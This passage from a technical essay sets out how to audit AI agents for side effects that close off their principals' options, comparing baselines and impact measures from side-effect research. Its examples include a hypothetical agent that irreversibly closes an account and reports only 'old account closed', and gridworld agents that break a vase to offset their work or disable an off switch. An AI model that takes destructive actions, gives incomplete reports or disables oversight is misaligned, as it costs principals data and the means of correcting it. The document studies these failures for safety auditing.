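The choice of comparison can change the finding. Suppose the old provider had announced that it would delete all engagement data at the end of the month. If the agent had done nothing, the firm would still have lost its history. But a competent person given the same job would probably have seen the announcement and exported the data first. An evaluator who compares the outcome with doing nothing would therefore find that the agent caused no loss, while one who compares it with doing the job well would find that the agent lost the firm five years of data.

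The baseline is the state of affairs that a reviewer compares the outcome with. Three baselines come from research on training agents, and each has a known flaw. In an audit, a reviewer who knows what the task was can use three more.

### Baselines from research on training

- The starting state is the situation at the moment the agent began work.
- The inaction baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start.
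- The stepwise inaction baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing in place of one particular action, with everything it did earlier left as it was.

Suppose the newsletter agent worked from Monday to Thursday, and an employee deleted an old mailing list on Wednesday. The list exists in the starting state but not in the inaction baseline, because the employee would have deleted it whatever the agent did.

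"Doing nothing" is ambiguous. Krakovna and colleagues treat it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, but they also mention a definition under which nobody ever deploys the agent. If the agent sat idle, the firm would wait until Friday for a migration that didn't happen, whereas a firm that never had the agent might have given the job to an employee, who might also have closed the account.

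Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on an assumption. Using the starting state means assuming that things were arranged well when the agent arrived. Using the inaction baseline means assuming that events already under way were heading somewhere good, and using the stepwise version means assuming that people keep readjusting to what the agent does. None of these assumptions holds for every task.

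### Sushi, a vase and an open door

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three baselines in gridworlds by training agents with a penalty based on each. For each method, they tried eight penalty weights and kept the best. They scaled the results so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. A score of 0 therefore means none of the eight weights produced the desired behaviour.

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent must reach a goal square, which takes the same time whether or not it touches the dish. With the starting state as the baseline, agents that used relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt and scored 0, because an eaten dish is a permanent change from that state. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, the scores were close to 1,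 because the person eats the dish in the baseline too.

Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. A reviewer who only compares a firm's systems before and after the agent's work makes a similar mistake, blaming the agent for changes other people made, such as the employee's deletion of the mailing list. If developers trained agents on such findings, the agents might learn to stop employees from deleting their own files. A before-and-after comparison is still a good way to find out what changed, as long as the reviewer then asks who changed it.

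The Vase world has the same belt, but it carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns its reward by taking the vase off. With the inaction baseline, many agents took the vase off, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. They did this because the vase breaks in the baseline, so the outcome departs from the baseline for as long as the vase stays intact. Under several of the penalties, agents scored 0 in this world, while agents with no penalty scored 0.98.

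This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes its own work to get back to the baseline. It did not happen when the inaction baseline was combined with undiscounted relative reachability, which counts only permanent losses. The agents could always have put the vase back, so taking it off had closed no options, and they left it alone.

An auditor can make the same mistake with a subscription. Suppose a firm tells an agent to stop a $1,200 renewal due on the 15th. The agent cancels it on the 10th, reports success, and mistakenly reactivates it on the 14th. The firm ends up where it would have been if the agent had done nothing, so an auditor who uses the inaction baseline finds no loss. But on the 13th the firm had $1,200 free to spend and thought the matter was settled, and the agent's mistake then took that option away.

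Stepwise inaction passed both tests. It penalises each action once, when the agent takes it, so an agent gains nothing by undoing the action later. However, it can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual fix is to predict what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing, and compare that with what would happen if it skipped the action and did nothing.

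Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, show that this repair isn't enough. In their Door example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for walking away. (The Door is a worked example, which the researchers did not run as an experiment.)

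The newsletter agent's closure of the account raises the same problem as the open door. A reviewer who compares the minute before the closing call with the minute after finds the history still on the old provider's servers. The provider deletes it on day 30 and would do so whatever the agent did that day, so comparing single steps never shows the loss. If the reviewer instead follows the effects of the closing call through to day 30, the loss appears, but an agent that warned the firm after closing the account would look no better than one that wrote "old account closed" and stopped.

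### Why the later work compares from the start

The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing the outcome with inaction from the start of the task. Had the agent done nothing, the vase indoors would have stayed intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. Closing the door is also offsetting, because it undoes the agent's earlier action, but here offsetting is desirable.

Victoria Krakovna, posting on the forum LessWrong as Vika (2020), explains the conflict more fully in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Stepwise comparison stops counting an effect once the agent has set it in motion. This prevents offsetting, but it also gives the agent no incentive to prevent any harm the effect will cause. In the post's other example, a car that has accelerated will roll through a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it brakes. Braking offsets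 the acceleration, so a baseline that removes every incentive to offset also removes the incentive to brake.

Whether an agent should undo an effect depends on whether the task was meant to produce that effect. Saving the vase on the belt was the purpose of that task, while opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. Vika proposes making the comparison from the start of the task and relying on the task reward to protect the intended result, for example by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase is intact.

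Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans raise three objections in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021). A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of that work. Many tasks have no clear end. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the problem remains unsolved and needs a new baseline.

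These objections matter less in an audit, because a reviewer doesn't have to express the task's purpose as a reward. The reviewer can list what the task was meant to achieve and count it as a loss if any of that is undone. In the subscription example, the list would include the cancelled renewal, so the agent's mistake on the 14th would count as a loss.

Vika also suggests a hybrid, which restarts the inaction comparison each time the agent earns a reward for the task. A reviewer can restart it at each stage of a job. If the newsletter agent had stopped once the list was safely with the new provider, the firm would have had a working newsletter and its old account would still be open, with all its history. That comparison separates the effects of closing the account from those of the migration, which a comparison with total inaction can't do.

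### When doing nothing ends in a crash

All the inaction baselines share another weakness, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. If the driver stops acting at any point, the car crashes. An agent that drives the car but spills coffee over the seats gets no penalty for the coffee, because the crash it is compared with is much worse. Lindner and colleagues add that using inaction from the start as the baseline doesn't help if the agent took over a car that was already moving.

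Agents that run something continuously are in the same position. Suppose an agent manages a firm's web servers, and the site would fail within an hour without it. Almost anything the agent does, including deleting a month of customer messages to free up space, will look harmless compared with an hour of inaction.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define without referring to a particular task. In the comments on Vika's post, Alex Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and comparing the agent with that. Vika says in reply to a similar question that a baseline in training should represent what happens by default, since working out what *should* happen usually takes human input specific to each setting. A reviewer can supply that input because they have only one setting to consider.

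### Three baselines that suit an audit

The reviewer can compare the outcome with what a person of ordinary skill in this work would have done with the same instruction, budget and deadline. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) similarly measures harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a chosen default action. In medicine, the default might be a placebo when judging a drug, or standard clinical practice when judging a doctor's negligent decision. A firm could ask several people who move mailing lists for a living what they do before they close an account, preferably without telling them what went wrong.

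Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object to measuring harm against a default action. If a doctor prescribes the standard drug to a patient with a very rare allergy, the doctor has taken the default action, so the comparison shows no harm even though the drug hurt the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the question in such a case is about the drug, so the right default is no treatment. An audit needs both comparisons, because an agent can close off an option while doing what any competent person would have done. Comparing the agent with a competent person shows whether it did worse than the principal could expect, but establishing the loss requires another baseline.

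The reviewer can compare the outcome with the course of action that would have left the principal the most choices while still finishing the job on time and within budget. For the newsletter firm, that means paying monthly, leaving out the apology, and either exporting the history or leaving the old account open for a while.

Comparing the outcome with the least option-closing course the agent could have taken sets a demanding standard, because almost any piece of work falls short of the best possible one. Richens and colleagues criticise a similar standard in medicine. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and a treatment that cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%. The treatment leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it. But if a reviewer compares it with the best available treatment for each patient, it counts as harmful whenever a different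 drug would have saved someone it failed to cure. Similarly, if an agent closed off more options than the least option-closing course would have, the loss was avoidable, but that isn't evidence that the agent was careless.

The reviewer can compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had asked the principal to decide before it acted. This depends on what the principal would have answered and whether the answer could have arrived in time.

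Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The collision is eight seconds away, and the manufacturer assumes that drivers need ten seconds to respond to an alert. The manufacturer therefore gave the car only two choices, to carry on or to hit the fence, and carrying on would have been worse. Bob says he would have avoided both the stationary car and the fence if the car had alerted him. If alerting Bob counts as a choice and he is right about his driving, the car did worse than it could have. Much of the dispute is therefore about which choices to count. The newsletter agent finished a day early, so it had at least some time to wait for a reply.

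### The deleted archive under six baselines

| Baseline | Where the history would be six months later | Finding | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | In the open account, as on the day work began | Closed | Nothing, and the finding would be the same if an employee had deleted the history |
| Inaction | In the open account, if the firm kept paying for it | Closed by the agent | The firm would have cancelled the account anyway without an export |
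| Stepwise inaction, for the closing call | In the open account, with the customer list already moved | Closed by that call | The firm would soon have closed the spare account itself without an export |
| Competent human | Probably in an export | Probably closed | Experienced people say they would have closed the account without looking |
| Least option-closing way | In an export or the open account | Closed | The provider offered no export and the firm couldn't keep the account open |
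| Asking first | Wherever the firm's answer would have left it | Open until the reviewer knows the likely answer | The firm would have replied "close it" |

Most rows support the finding that the agent closed this option, so that finding is fairly secure. The last row is the least certain. A busy manager might well have agreed if the agent had asked only "Shall I close the old account?", but probably not if the question had mentioned five years of unexported history.

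Each comparison should keep events outside the agent's control as they really were. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want to compare the agent with what this person was going to do on this occasion, not with an average over all occasions. This is easy to arrange in a simulator, but elsewhere the reviewer has to look for evidence. If a fire at the old provider destroyed all its customers' data on day 12, the history would have been lost even if the account had stayed open, so the inaction comparison has to include the fire.

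### When the loss would have happened anyway

Comparing the outcome with inaction amounts to what lawyers call the but-for test, the test of whether the loss would have occurred without the agent's action. Beckers and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with a case from the philosophical literature. Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so by this test the heart attack did him no harm, which seems wrong.

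Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces an outcome before another can. Suppose an agent deletes a backup on 1 June that the firm's retention rule would have deleted on 8 June, and the firm wants it on 1 July. By the but-for test, the agent caused the firm no loss, because the backup would have been gone by 1 July anyway.

Beckers and colleagues use a definition of causation that lets a reviewer keep some facts as they actually were while imagining that the action didn't happen. The cannonball didn't kill Batman. If that stays fixed and the heart attack doesn't happen, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Similarly, the retention rule didn't delete this backup, because the agent had already done so. If that stays fixed and the agent doesn't delete the backup, the firm still has it, so the agent caused the loss.

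On this account, an agent harms someone only if it causes a loss and the outcome is worse than a default level, which represents what the person could expect. The firm's rule gave it no reason to expect the backup on 1 July, so the agent arguably did the firm no harm on that date. If the firm had wanted the backup on 5 June, the agent would have harmed the firm by either test.

Richens and colleagues handle pre-emption by separating total harm from direct harm. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. The total harm is zero, since Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. To find the direct harm, they ignore the effect of Alice's theft on Eve, so Bob comes out one set of clubs worse off. They argue that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone specifies total or direct harm.

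The simplest approach for an audit is to measure how much longer the option would have lasted. The agent deprived the firm of seven days of access to the backup. The loss is larger if the firm would have used those days to extend the backup's life, and records of the firm extending earlier backups would be good evidence that it would have.

Holding facts fixed can also produce bad answers, as Richens and colleagues show with a soldier drowning in a river. One sniper will shoot the soldier if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The definition that Beckers and colleagues use implies that the officer harmed the soldier, because it holds fixed that the first sniper didn't fire, and a rescue would then have succeeded. In fact, the first sniper would have fired if the officer had attempted a rescue.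 A reviewer who holds a fact fixed should therefore say which one and why. In the backup example, the reason is that the agent actually did the deleting.

Sometimes a third party repairs the damage. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals money from Bob and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. Bob is no poorer, so if the only test is whether he ended up below his default, he wasn't harmed. PocketOS got its data back on Sunday because Railway had kept copies, but that doesn't change what the agent did on Friday. The reviewer should record the closure and the repair separately, with dates.

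### Two agents, or an agent and a silent principal

Suppose two agents work for the newsletter firm, and each sends the old provider a request to close the account. Either request would have been enough. If the account was already closed when the second request arrived, this is pre-emption again, and the agent that sent the first request closed it. The provider's log should show the order of events.

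If the provider processed both requests in the same nightly batch, the firm would have lost its history even if one of the agents had not sent its request. A reviewer who applies the but-for test to each agent separately would therefore find neither responsible. Beckers and colleagues' definition allows a cause to consist of several events together, so the two requests jointly caused the closure and each is "part of a cause". In an audit, the reviewer should compare the outcome with what would have happened if neither agent had sent a request, and attribute the loss to the two agents together.

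One way to divide the loss between the agents is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each agent adds over every order in which the agents could have joined in. If each of two agents made a request that was sufficient to cause the loss, the rule assigns each agent half. But it ignores who acted first, so it would also split the loss equally when one request clearly caused all of it. It is a way to divide a loss after the reviewer has established who caused it.

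In the original case, the firm had a part in the loss because it stayed silent for 30 days. The history would have survived if the agent had not closed the account, and it might also have survived if the firm had written to the old provider in time. Beckers and colleagues accept that failing to act can be a cause, as when someone promises to water a neighbour's plants and doesn't. So the closure still counts as a cause of the loss, alongside the firm's silence.

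Whether the firm's silence counts against it depends on what the firm could be expected to do. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give a treatment that the guidelines require with a passer-by who has no duty to the patient. Both do nothing and the patient dies, but treatment is the default only for the doctor. The firm had read only "old account closed", so it resembles the passer-by. If the agent had written "engagement history not copied; the provider deletes it in 30 days", the firm would have been more like the doctor, and much of the responsibility for what happened after that message would have moved to it.

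The agent's uninformative report was also an omission, and the reviewer should test it separately from the closure by asking whether anyone at the firm would have acted on the purge date if the agent had reported it. If the firm usually answers such messages within a day, someone probably would have.

### Reporting the baseline with the finding

Whenever reviewers find that an agent closed off options, they should name the baseline they used and say whether another reasonable baseline would reverse the finding. They should choose the main baseline before measuring the loss. Otherwise someone with a stake in the result, such as the developer or an angry customer, can pick the baseline that makes the agent look most harmless or most harmful.

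A sensible main baseline for measuring the loss is the same run without the action in question, continued to the date when the principal wanted the option. A finding about the archive might then read: "Compared with leaving the old account open after the migration, closing it deprived the firm of its engagement history from day 30. This finding would not hold if the firm had been about to close the account itself without an export."

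The reviewer should be more cautious about the prepayment. On the Thursday, the firm had $9,600 less to spend than if the agent had done nothing, but doing nothing would also have left it without a migration. It had $6,800 less than it would have had on the monthly plan. A competent person who expected the firm to stay for two years might also have prepaid, in which case the agent tied up no extra money. The reviewer should report the $6,800, name the monthly plan as the baseline, and add that the figure could be zero if the baseline is what a competent person would have done.

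## Measuring how much was closed

Once the reviewer has chosen a baseline, they must measure the difference between the state the agent left behind, s, and the baseline state, b. Researchers have proposed several formulas for this, which differ in which losses they count and in whether a gain offsets a loss elsewhere.

### From one lost state to many lost tasks

The simplest formulas build on reachability. The reachability of state y from state x is

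R(x; y) = max E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and "max" means that whoever is acting follows the best policy. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, a state 30 steps away has 0.74, and a state nobody can reach has 0. If γ is 1, delay doesn't matter, and reachability is the probability of ever reaching y.

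With a discount, the formula can measure partial closure. If retrieving a file used to take three steps and now takes 30, its reachability has fallen by 0.23 with the discount and not at all without it. But the number of steps is a poor measure of cost. Krakovna and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even if that step is very expensive. A firm that could recover its data tomorrow for $1 million would seem to have lost almost nothing.

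Unreachability measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline:

Unreachability = 1 − R(s; b)

This measure is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if nobody can restore the baseline state. Its weakness is that a single irreversible change brings it to 1, so an agent that has broken one vase scores the same as one that has broken a hundred.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in the Box world, a gridworld in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could later push it back. But the agent would then be on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state on either path. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both paths, and agents trained with an unreachability penalty pushed the box into the corner. They scored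 0 under all three baselines, the same as agents with no penalty.

Relative reachability solves this problem by looking at every possible state, not just the baseline:

Relative reachability = (1/n) Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all n possible states x, and states that have become easier to reach count as 0. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. Far fewer states become unreachable when the box is on the right. Agents trained with relative reachability took the longer path and scored close to 1.

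So did agents trained with attainable utility, which replaces states with goals:

Attainable utility change = (1/m) Σ |V_g(b) − V_g(s)|

V_g(s) is the most an agent starting from s could achieve towards goal g, and m is the number of goals. The vertical bars mean the formula counts a rise the same as a fall. Goals can be a matter of degree, such as keeping as many subscribers as possible. In their 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues also divide the total change by what the agent could achieve by doing nothing, so that the result doesn't depend on whether someone scores the goals out of 1 or out of 100.

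In the future-task reward, the goals are jobs that somebody might ask for next. Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that side effects matter because people may want to do other things in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken a vase can't later put flowers in it. The reward is

Future-task reward = β D Σ P(i) V_i(s)

P(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and V_i(s) is how well the agent could do it from the state s it leaves behind. β sets how much later tasks matter compared with the current one. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at each earlier step. A reviewer looks only at the end, so they can drop β and D and average V_i(s) over the later tasks.

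In deterministic environments, a version with a baseline replaces V_i(s) with the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(b). This filter means the agent earns no credit for making something possible that would have been impossible by default. In the Sushi world, agents without the filter always took the dish off the belt, since a later task might involve it, while agents with the filter never did. Krakovna and colleagues show that, in deterministic environments, the filtered reward gives agents the same incentives as relative reachability.

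They tested the idea in Soko-coin, based on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent has to collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way, and it can save time by pushing boxes into places it can't get them out of. Collected coins disappear, so completing the task always involves some irreversible change.

| Reward added to the task | Boxes stuck per run, 2 boxes | Boxes stuck per run, 3 boxes |
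|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximated | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility had no effect, because the agent lost that reward as soon as it picked up a coin and then had no reason to be careful with the boxes. The approximated future-task reward prevented roughly two thirds to three quarters of the side effects. It used a small neural network to estimate how well the agent could do each future task, and sampled ten tasks at a time.

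### Twelve later tasks

Suppose a reviewer lists twelve things the newsletter firm might want to do six months after the migration and scores each from 0 to 1 by the chance that the firm could do it within an acceptable time and budget. The baseline is inaction, in which the firm would still be with its old provider.

| Later task | At the baseline | After the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| Send the next issue, and five other routine jobs | 1 each | 1 each |
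| Win back readers who drifted away years ago | 1 | 0 |
| Chart five years of readership | 1 | 0 |
| Show an advertiser three years of opening rates | 1 | 0 |
| List readers who stopped opening during the past year | 1 | 0.5 |
| Try two headlines on two halves of the list | 0 | 1 |
| Send new readers an automatic series of emails | 0 | 1 |

The firm could have done ten of these tasks at the baseline. It has completely lost three and half lost a fourth, and it has gained two. The size of the closure depends on what the reviewer does with the gains:

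- Relative reachability leaves the gains out: (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/12 = 3.5/12, or 29%.
- Attainable utility change adds them to the losses: (3.5 + 2)/12 = 5.5/12, or 46%.
- Net loss subtracts them from the losses: (3.5 − 2)/12 = 1.5/12, or 13%.

(Unreachability would probably be 1, and it would have been 1 if the only thing missing were a single old log entry.)

Leaving out the gains makes sense when the question is what the agent closed. Being able to try two headlines doesn't help the firm win back old readers, so it doesn't reduce that loss.

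Adding the gains to the losses counts the two new abilities as damage, which suits a training penalty better than a review for the firm. In a gridworld with an off switch, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch when the baseline was inaction, while agents penalised for all changes left it alone. They also note that penalising all changes can hinder useful work. If the agent acquired new powers for *itself*, such as administrator rights, the reviewer should report them separately.

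Net loss measures whether the firm has fewer options overall, but it counts any gain as making up for any loss of the same size. An agent could therefore make up for deleting an archive by switching on a few features nobody had asked for. The gains may still help to justify what the agent did, but the firm can judge that only if it sees both figures.

Whether the three results differ depends on the baseline. If the reviewer compares the outcome with the same migration but with the old account left open, the firm has the two new features in both cases. There are then no gains to count, and all three formulas give 3.5/12.

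The average also depends on which tasks are listed. Adding twelve routine jobs that the firm can still do would halve the measured loss to 3.5/24, even though the firm had lost just as much. The average also weights every task equally, whereas Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value more. If winning back old readers matters five times as much to the firm as any other task, the loss rises from 29% to 7.5/16, or 47%. A percentage therefore means little unless the reviewer publishes the list and the weights with it.

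### Goals that come to light later

The formulas so far compare two states at one moment. A reviewer is usually in a different position, because the agent has finished and the principal has since discovered what they want. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, propose a measure that fits this better, the delayed specification score. An agent works for t steps without knowing its true goal, then learns the goal and pursues it as well as it can:

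Score = average over goals g of [ Σ γ^i g(s_i) + γ^t V_g(s_t) ]

The sum runs over the steps before the agent learns the goal, from 0 to t − 1, and g(s_i) is the value of the state at step i under that goal. The other term is the most the agent can still achieve once it knows the goal. The score is the average over all the goals that might be the true one.

For the newsletter firm, the sum would include the value of six months of working newsletters, and the other term would be 0 for any goal that requires the lost history. The score is therefore higher when the agent has done useful work and lower when it has made goals impossible, which makes it the closest of these measures to an audit. A score of, say, 40 is meaningless on its own, so the reviewer also has to calculate the score for the baseline and report the difference.

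Turner and colleagues also prove what an agent in this position should do. The expected value of its plan, rescaled so that different discount factors are comparable, equals

(1 − γ) E[ Σ γ^i R̄(s_i) ] + E[ γ^(t+1) POWER(s_t) ]

R̄ is the average reward across the possible goals, and it is summed from step 0 to step t. POWER is the average, across the possible goals, of the best result the agent could achieve from its current state, excluding the current step.

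The proof splits the agent's time at the moment it learns the goal. Before then, the agent can't favour the true goal over the others, so only the average reward across goals matters. Afterwards, it pursues the true goal as well as it can, so the value of its position at that moment depends on how well it could pursue each possible goal from there. The best plan balances expected reward now against the ability to pursue many goals later.

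How the trade comes out depends on how soon the goal is likely to come to light. If there is a fixed chance p of learning it at each step, each state is worth

(1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable value

Suppose a cautious state has an average reward of 0.5 and an average attainable value of 6, while a reckless state has 0.8 and 2. If p is 10%, the cautious state is worth 1.05 and the reckless one 0.92. If p is 1%, they are worth 0.56 and 0.81, so the agent should take the higher reward and give up the options, because nobody is likely to use them soon.

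The theorem assumes that the agent knows how likely each goal is, and that the person eventually reveals the true goal in full at a time that doesn't depend on what the agent does. It doesn't show that training with attainable utility produces the best plan, and Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method from the theorem.

The experiments compared an ordinary agent with a conservative one trained with an attainable-utility penalty based on 20 random goals. The true goal was revealed after ten steps. One gridworld was the box puzzle described above, and in the other, the agent could bump into a person pacing back and forth.

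| | Box puzzle | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals on which the conservative agent did better, out of 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 493 (49%) |
| Its average advantage on the random goals | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Its median advantage on the random goals | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Its advantage on the designers' own goal | 472 | 495 |

In the box puzzle, caution usually helped. In the other world, it made almost no difference for a typical random goal, and the average benefit was positive only because the conservative agent did much better on a few goals. Turner and colleagues don't know why the two worlds differ.

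The conservative agent did much better than the ordinary agent on the designers' own goal, which was to reach the target without the side effect. This was expected, since earlier researchers had designed the method to pass exactly these tests. More interestingly, it also did almost as well as the ordinary agent on the exact opposite goal, trailing by 2 points in one world and 20 in the other, so it could still have served its designers if they had got the goal backwards.

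The pacing person is the more instructive case for a reviewer, because the choice of goals decided whether the measure detected the harm at all. Bumping into someone makes no difference to the median random goal, but it is a disaster for the designers' goal.

### Beyond small grids

These are early results from worlds a few squares wide, where researchers could calculate every value exactly or nearly so. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is not practical in anything more complex than a gridworld. SafeLife, a larger simulated world for testing side effects, was far too large for the exact methods of Turner and colleagues.

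Later work has mostly reused the form of these formulas. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the attainable-utility penalty but replaces the attainable utilities with scores from any set of evaluators, such as smaller models. It uses this penalty to restrain agents on coding tasks and in games. The scores can be about anything, so the penalty no longer measures which options remain.

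### Whose abilities count

A more basic objection to using these formulas in an audit is that they measure the agent's options, not the principal's. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* raises this objection against relative reachability and attainable utility, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises it against attainable utility and the future-task approach.

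The principals' options can shrink while the agent's do not, and vice versa. Suppose an agent changes the password to a firm's account and keeps the new one to itself. The agent can still reach everything it could before, so the formulas show no loss, although they would show a serious one if they measured the firm's access instead. Now suppose an agent finishes a job, hands over the account and deletes its own access key, as a careful contractor would. The formulas show a large loss because the agent can do much less than before, even though the firm has lost nothing.

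The formulas don't require the agent to be the one who acts next, so a reviewer can let V_g(s) stand for what the firm's own staff could achieve from state s with their permissions, money and skills. But the formulas also assume that whoever acts next follows the best possible policy, and staff may not. For example, they won't restore a backup they don't know about, even if restoring it would take two clicks.

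Empowerment is an alternative that can be applied directly to people. It measures how much someone's actions determine what happens next:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

A is the series of actions the person takes, S′ is the state that results, and I is their mutual information, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. "Max" means that the person chooses among actions in the way that makes I largest. Someone who can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, and if an agent's work leaves them with four, they have two bits. If their actions make no difference to the outcome, they have zero bits.

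Empowerment appeals to reviewers because nobody has to list any goals. It has also worked outside gridworlds. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the next step is hard to predict, leaving that decision to the programmer. In a study, 18 people preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted from it. However, the training method estimates empowerment from how predictable the text is, so it can't be used to count the options a finished job has removed. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* links agents' own empowerment to the average reward they could earn across many goals, but it doesn't measure their users' options.

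Empowerment has a serious limitation for an audit because it depends on how many outcomes a person can choose between, not on which outcomes they are. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that takes the sushi off the conveyor belt, destroys it and puts a vase there instead. This replaces one set of possible states with another, so empowerment could stay the same. If the newsletter agent had deleted three reports and enabled three new ones, the firm's empowerment might not have changed, even if the firm needed the old reports for a court case. Empowerment also depends on how someone describes the available actions, which Turner and colleagues consider inappropriate.

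Two more recent proposals measure human power and bring goals back in. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, in effect count how many goals a person can reach, given what they know and how well they reason. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, from 2026, derives a similar formula from a list of principles:

Power = log₂ Σ C_g^ζ

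C_g is the probability that the person attains goal g if they pursue it, discounted for delay. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and their expectations of others. ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that gives reliable options more weight than uncertain ones. The paper suggests a value of 2. With that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1), or one bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 0.5²), or zero bits.

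Because the formula allows for mistakes, adding options can reduce a person's power. An agent that leaves a firm 3,000 unlabelled backup files has preserved everything, but the staff may have little chance of finding the right one. Relative reachability calculated for a perfect actor would not show this loss.

For the twelve tasks, the human-power formula puts the firm's power at log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, before the migration and log₂(8 + 0.25), or 3.04 bits, after it, a loss of 0.28 bits. If the migration had opened four new tasks instead of two, the firm's power would have risen to 3.36 bits, even though the firm would still have lost everything that depended on its history. By design, the formula depends only on the distribution of the values, not on which goal has which value, so it has the same limitation as empowerment. It can support a finding that the firm is better or worse placed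 overall, but a reviewer who wants to know what was lost has to compare the goals one at a time.

Neither paper tested its formula on people. The 2025 paper gives algorithms and works through stylised situations, and the 2026 paper leaves large-scale estimation to later work.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) connects the two approaches. If a person can attain many goals, their behaviour must reveal something about which one they are pursuing, and empowerment limits how much it can reveal. High goal-based power therefore guarantees a minimum level of empowerment. The paper also mentions that a system trained to increase people's ability to attain goals can game the choice of which goals count. A developer auditing their own agent could similarly game the choice of tasks.

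### Trying the tasks

Krakovna and colleagues estimate the future-task reward with a procedure that doesn't require a list of every possible state, which no reviewer could make for a firm. The program draws a later task at random, attempts it in simulation from the state the agent has reached, and records how long it takes. In the version with a baseline, a second simulated agent attempts the same task from the baseline state. The program repeats this and averages the results.

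A reviewer can do much the same with real systems. They need a list of later tasks, which is a separate problem, and two isolated copies of the firm's systems. One copy is in the state the agent left behind, and the other is in the baseline state, rebuilt from a snapshot. An employee or another AI agent then attempts each task in both copies, with the permissions, budget and time that the firm would really have. If an AI agent does this, it shouldn't be much more capable than the people who would normally do the work.

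Attempting the tasks in both copies helps the reviewer avoid blaming the agent for the tester's shortcomings. If the tester can't produce a readership chart from the baseline copy either, the failure isn't evidence that the agent closed anything. A tester who has just worked out how to do a task will find it easier the next time, so the reviewer can use different testers for the two copies, or have half the testers start with one copy and half with the other.

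If the tester produces the chart, the option is open, but a failure is weaker evidence that it is closed, because someone else may know where to look. For example, a tester who had only PocketOS's own view of its hosting account would have reported the database as lost while the provider still held a copy.

Some tasks can't be tried. A reviewer can't rehearse a negotiation with a landlord who has already learned the firm's highest price, or email 4,000 customers to find out whether they still trust the sender. The reviewer can enter a range of values for such tasks. If nobody could tell whether the firm can still list the readers who stopped opening its emails during the past year, that task's value would be between 0 and 1, and the firm's loss between 3/12 and 4/12.

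Repeated attempts narrow the range slowly. If the tester succeeds in two of four attempts at that task, the best estimate of the success rate is 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.85. The total loss would then be between 26% and 32%. Uncertainty about one task has little effect on the average, but it matters a great deal if that is the task the firm cares about.

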